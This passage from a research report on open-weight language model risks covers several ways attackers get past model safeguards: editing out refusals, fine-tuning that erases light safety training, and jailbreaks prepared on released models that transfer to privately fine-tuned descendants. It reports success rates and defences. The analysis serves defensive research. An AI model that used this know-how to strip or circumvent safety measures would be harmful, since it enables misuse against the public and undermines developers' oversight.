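Direct misuse means that someone downloads the model and asks it for harmful help. Safeguard removal means that someone first trains the model further or edits its weights so that it stops refusing, and then asks. Surrogate risk means that someone uses the model to prepare attacks on other systems. If attack transfer rises and then falls as models are hardened, that would affect only surrogate risk.

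| Refusal training | Direct misuse | Safeguard removal | Surrogate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The model answers most harmful requests | There is nothing to remove | Attacks are easy to find but may not transfer |
| Light | The model refuses plain requests but is easy to jailbreak | Cheap | Possibly the highest of the three, but untested |
| Thorough | The model resists more jailbreaks | Usually still cheap | Attacks are harder to find and transfer unpredictably |

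Refusal training clearly reduces direct misuse. Even light training makes a model much less likely to comply with plain harmful requests, as Meade and colleagues showed with their lightly hardened model.

Removing safeguards makes the three releases more alike, because once the refusals are gone, the risk depends on what the model can do. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reports that editing out refusals takes minutes on consumer hardware, and that altered copies of nearly every popular model appear within days of its release. People can then download an altered copy without knowing how to make one.

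*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises developers to judge an open-weight model by the most that a skilled attacker could get out of it, not by how it behaves on release. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models.

### Safety training that comes off easily

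Some safety training disappears even when nobody is trying to remove it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives an example. The researchers edited out Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusals, then trained safe behaviour back in. The training penalised internal activations that a small classifier, called a probe, associated with harmful answers. It changed only an adapter, a small set of parameters added to the model, and took at most 50 steps.

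The researchers then fine-tuned this model and the original Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same 400 conversations. A judge scored both models' answers to 40 harmful requests on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful and useful).

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After harmless conversations only | After conversations that were 20% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
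| Version with re-added safety training | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

The original model and the one with re-added safety training looked about equally safe at the start. Harmless fine-tuning then removed almost all of the re-added safety but left the original model's safety intact. Three other versions with re-added safety training lost their safety in the same way.

Other tests did not reveal this weakness. Under two kinds of jailbreak, the model with re-added safety scored 0.07 on both, while Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 0.10 and 0.59. When the researchers tried to edit out refusals again, its score rose only from 0.13 to 0.17, while the original model's rose from 0.09 to 0.76. A model can therefore resist jailbreaks and weight edits well and still lose its safety through ordinary training. This is another reason to doubt that a single number can describe how hardened a language model is.

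The researchers suggest, but did not test, that further training overrode the small adapter. If so, the result suggests that further training can override safety training that a developer adds late and in small amounts. It is weaker evidence about light refusal training in general, because the underlying model had already lost its refusals and the new training seldom taught it to refuse explicitly.

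Thorough safety training protected Llama 3 8B Instruct only against accidental loss of its safeguards. When a fifth of the conversations were harmful, all the models scored between 0.66 and 0.87. Accidental loss still matters because a company that fine-tunes an open model for customer service may not notice that it has removed the safeguards.

Several groups are trying to make safeguards harder to remove. Tse and colleagues consider filtering hazardous material out of the training data one of the most durable defences, since nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never had. But a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt, and filtering can't help models that have already finished training.

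Russinovich assumes the attacker will succeed in removing the refusals and tries to make the modified model useless. His method trains a model to behave normally as released, but to give plausible answers with critical mistakes once someone has edited out its refusals. Seven of the eight models he tested met the criteria he set in advance. After the attack on those seven, a judge found fatal flaws in 51% to 90% of answers to hazardous requests, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for undefended models after the same attack.

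Even with the defence, an attacker who compared 64 answers to each request could reconstruct a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the requests on one model, and for considerably more on some others. The defence also fails if an undefended copy of the model is public. Most importantly, it is designed to leave the released model's response to jailbreaks unchanged, so it does not reduce surrogate risk.

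### Private models built on a released one

A company that builds a product on an open-weight model often fine-tunes it on private data and keeps the new weights secret. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well that secrecy protects the model. The main figures below come from the paper's revised 2026 version.

Researchers fine-tuned eight released chat models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, separately on each of five harmless datasets covering general instructions, programming and mathematics, producing 40 private targets. The attacker had full access to the released model and knew that the target came from it, but could not query the target or see its training data. The test used 100 harmful requests, and a jailbreak counted as a success only if it worked on both the released model and the target.

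The table shows average success rates for five of the eight model families. The first two columns of results are from the 2023 search method, and the third is from an attack the paper introduces.

| Targets fine-tuned from | Prepared on Llama2-7B and Vicuna-7B | Prepared on the released model | New attack, prepared on the released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 0.6% | 9.4% | 62.6% |
| Llama3-8B | 1.4% | 12.4% | 75.8% |
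| DeepSeek-7B | 19.0% | 17.2% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.8% | 30.0% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 9.8% | 24.4% | 67.2% |

With the same search method, jailbreaks usually transferred better from the target's own ancestor than from the two outside models, though DeepSeek was a slight exception. On average, about 22% succeeded from the ancestor and 9% from the outside models. These averages cover seven families and leave out Llama2-7B, which was itself one of the outside models. The new attack succeeded 63% to 89% of the time across all eight families, and in every family it did better than running the 2023 method directly on the private models.

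The first version of the paper helps explain why ancestry matters so much. Of 88 jailbreaks that worked on the released Llama2-7B chat model, between 68 and 78 also worked on each of its fine-tuned versions. Meade and colleagues found the same chat model almost useless as a surrogate against other models. The two studies prepared their attacks differently, but the contrast suggests that a poor surrogate for attacking unrelated models can be a very good one for attacking models fine-tuned from it. The fine-tuned models still refused nearly all harmful requests made without a jailbreak, so their owners would have seen little sign of a problem.

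These targets probably stayed closer to their ancestors than many commercial models would, since fine-tuning in the first version was a single pass through each dataset at a low learning rate. The results also don't show whether light refusal training makes exposure worse, because all eight ancestors, which the paper calls "pretrained", were finished chat models with safety training. Their descendants were still exposed, so thorough refusal training evidently doesn't eliminate exposure.

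There is still a reason to be cautious about lightly trained releases in particular. Many of the most widely used open models have been adapted for commercial products, and Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in one popular base model can cause failures in many products at once. The developer can't push a fix to copies that people have downloaded.

Lightly trained checkpoints can also be closely related to a developer's finished models. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues found that, for prompt injection, intermediate versions of a defended model can help an attacker break the final one. A developer that publishes an early checkpoint and sells access to the finished model may be giving attackers the same help.

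### How much a new surrogate adds

People usually judge an open-weight release by its marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this as how much the release increases risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A model that can only do what downloadable models already do has a low marginal risk, even if it is dangerous.

OpenAI's assessment of its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, is an example of such a comparison. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological risks. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so the release added little to what was already public, at least on that test.

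A weakness of marginal risk is that it compares each release with a baseline that earlier releases have already raised. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that small increases can add up. If each of 20 releases raised the total risk by 2%, each would look acceptable alone, but together they would raise the total by almost half. The size of the real increases is uncertain, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

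The same idea applies to surrogates. Suppose an attacker wants answers to 100 harmful requests from a particular target. Attacks prepared on existing public models succeed for 20 of them, and attacks prepared on a newly released model succeed for 16, including 10 of the same ones. The new model's success rate is 16%, but it adds only 6 requests to what the attacker could already do. If the target is a descendant of the new model, the addition could be far larger. (These figures are invented.)

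Releasing a new model's weights probably adds only a little to the risk for unrelated targets, because attackers already have many surrogates. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists capable open models from four Chinese developers and cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate that the best open models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Angell and colleagues also showed that an attacker who can query a target can train a surrogate to resemble it, using only harmless answers.

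A capable surrogate doesn't guarantee success against the most closely guarded systems. In the *JailBound* experiments, attacks prepared on a Qwen 2.5 model transferred least to closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and second least to Google's Gemini models. A better surrogate might therefore improve transfer to the Anthropic and OpenAI models, but it is unknown whether a lightly hardened one would be better.

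Attackers can also change a model after downloading it. If weakening a model's safety training costs nothing, a model released at hardening level $h$ is as useful as the best surrogate at that level or any lower one:

$$R(h)=\max_{h'\le h}T(h')$$

$R(h)$ never falls as $h$ rises, even where $T(h)$ does. In the earlier invented example, the ordinary attacker succeeded 6% of the time with attacks from the most hardened surrogate and 20% of the time with attacks from a moderately hardened one. An attacker who could weaken the most hardened model to the moderate level would get 20% from either release. Attackers can also add a little refusal training to a model that has none, as Meade and colleagues did.

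So if a peak exists, it matters mainly for attackers who use released models without modifying them. This conclusion depends on a thoroughly trained model, once weakened, being much the same surrogate as one trained lightly from the start, which nobody has tested for language models. In one of the surveys, further training did make a hardened classifier useful again for attacking ordinary targets.

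Releasing one more lightly trained model probably adds little surrogate risk if it has no close relatives in use. The case for concern is much stronger when the release would give attackers a close relative of a deployed system, but that concern applies to thoroughly trained models too.

### Policies on open weights in 2026

Governments have not settled on a common approach. In the United States, the Trump administration has introduced a framework for advanced models that is in practice a licensing system, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). In October 2026 the framework's text was still not public, and it was unclear which models it covered.

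Much of the US technology industry opposes new limits. By 3 August, more than 270 organisations had signed an industry letter of 24 July urging policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open weights, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open models, citing benefits such as lower costs across many industries, as Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

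China's government encourages open releases but wants control over them. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing, and for AI that is secure and controllable. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government has not yet decided how to balance openness and control.

The European Union has more specific requirements. As Tse and colleagues summarise them, providers of open models that pose systemic risks must evaluate the models, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity protections. A company that significantly changes such a model can become its provider under the rules.

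Researchers have mostly moved away from treating release as a choice between open and closed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends several tiers of access and release decisions based on concrete, testable safety criteria. Tse and colleagues propose full release for low-risk models, staged or restricted release for models with tolerable risks, and suspension for the most dangerous. They give GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Z.AI first let selected security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

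As of December 2026, no major release policy or model report appears to measure how well attacks prepared on a model transfer to other systems. The framework by Tse and colleagues comes close, because it lists shared adversarial weaknesses as a risk of popular base models, but the tests it recommends before release concern tampering and dangerous capabilities. Adversarial testing normally targets the new model itself, which reveals little about how useful that model would be for preparing attacks on other systems.

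This gap is understandable because there is little evidence that surrogate risk differs much between releases. Incentives may also contribute. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that private companies have limited reasons to develop strong safeguards for open models. They have even less reason to measure surrogate risk, since much of the harm would fall on other companies.

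### Testing before release and its costs

Awad and colleagues propose evaluating a hardened model on how readily attacks made on it transfer to other models, as well as on how well it resists attacks from elsewhere. Their evidence comes from image classifiers, but a language-model developer could report the same measurements. The most useful report would compare the new model with existing public surrogates, using the same attacks and targets. It should also give the targets' responses to the same requests without the attack, so that readers can tell whether an attack transferred or the target would have answered anyway.

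This comparison mainly requires computing time. Meade and colleagues limited the search for each suffix to one day. At that limit, preparing three suffixes on the new model and on each of four existing ones could take 15 days if the searches ran one after another. If success rates are around 20%, distinguishing a difference of five percentage points from chance also takes at least 500 requests per surrogate, assuming the results are independent.

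Publishing the results could help attackers choose a surrogate. The disclosure game for classifiers suggested that secrecy helps little against well-informed attackers but more against naive ones. A developer could limit the harm by warning the owners of vulnerable systems before publication and publishing only overall rates.

Testing a model against its relatives is probably the best use of a limited budget, because the evidence for shared weaknesses is strongest there. The developer can start with its own deployed systems. It can then imitate products that other companies haven't built yet by fine-tuning the new model on a few ordinary tasks, as Tan and colleagues did. In the first version of their paper, each fine-tuning run took about 45 minutes on eight high-end graphics processors, so five runs would take about 30 processor-hours. Larger models would need considerably more processor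 time.

The same fine-tuned copies would show whether the model's safety training survives harmless use. That test would have exposed the weakness of the re-added safety training in the Llama 3 experiment.

If the result is bad, the developer could retrain its deployed systems or screen their inputs. Tan and colleagues report a lightweight screening defence that reduces transfer from ancestor models while preserving normal performance. The developer could also withhold the checkpoint closest to a commercial product, but this would make some research harder, since experiments such as those of Chang and colleagues depend on public base models.

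A developer with several related models could also vary their safety training so that they don't all share the same weaknesses. The evidence for this is mixed. When Chang and colleagues replaced safety training examples, the model's responses changed mainly for jailbreaks resembling those examples. Varying only the harmless training data seems to help even less, since jailbreaks still transferred to descendants that Tan and colleagues had trained for quite different tasks.

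Each variant would need its own safety data and evaluation, and some might be weaker than others. Companies that fine-tune someone else's open model could add their own safety training for the same reason. They would need to retest the model after every later round of fine-tuning, because a small amount of added safety training may not last.
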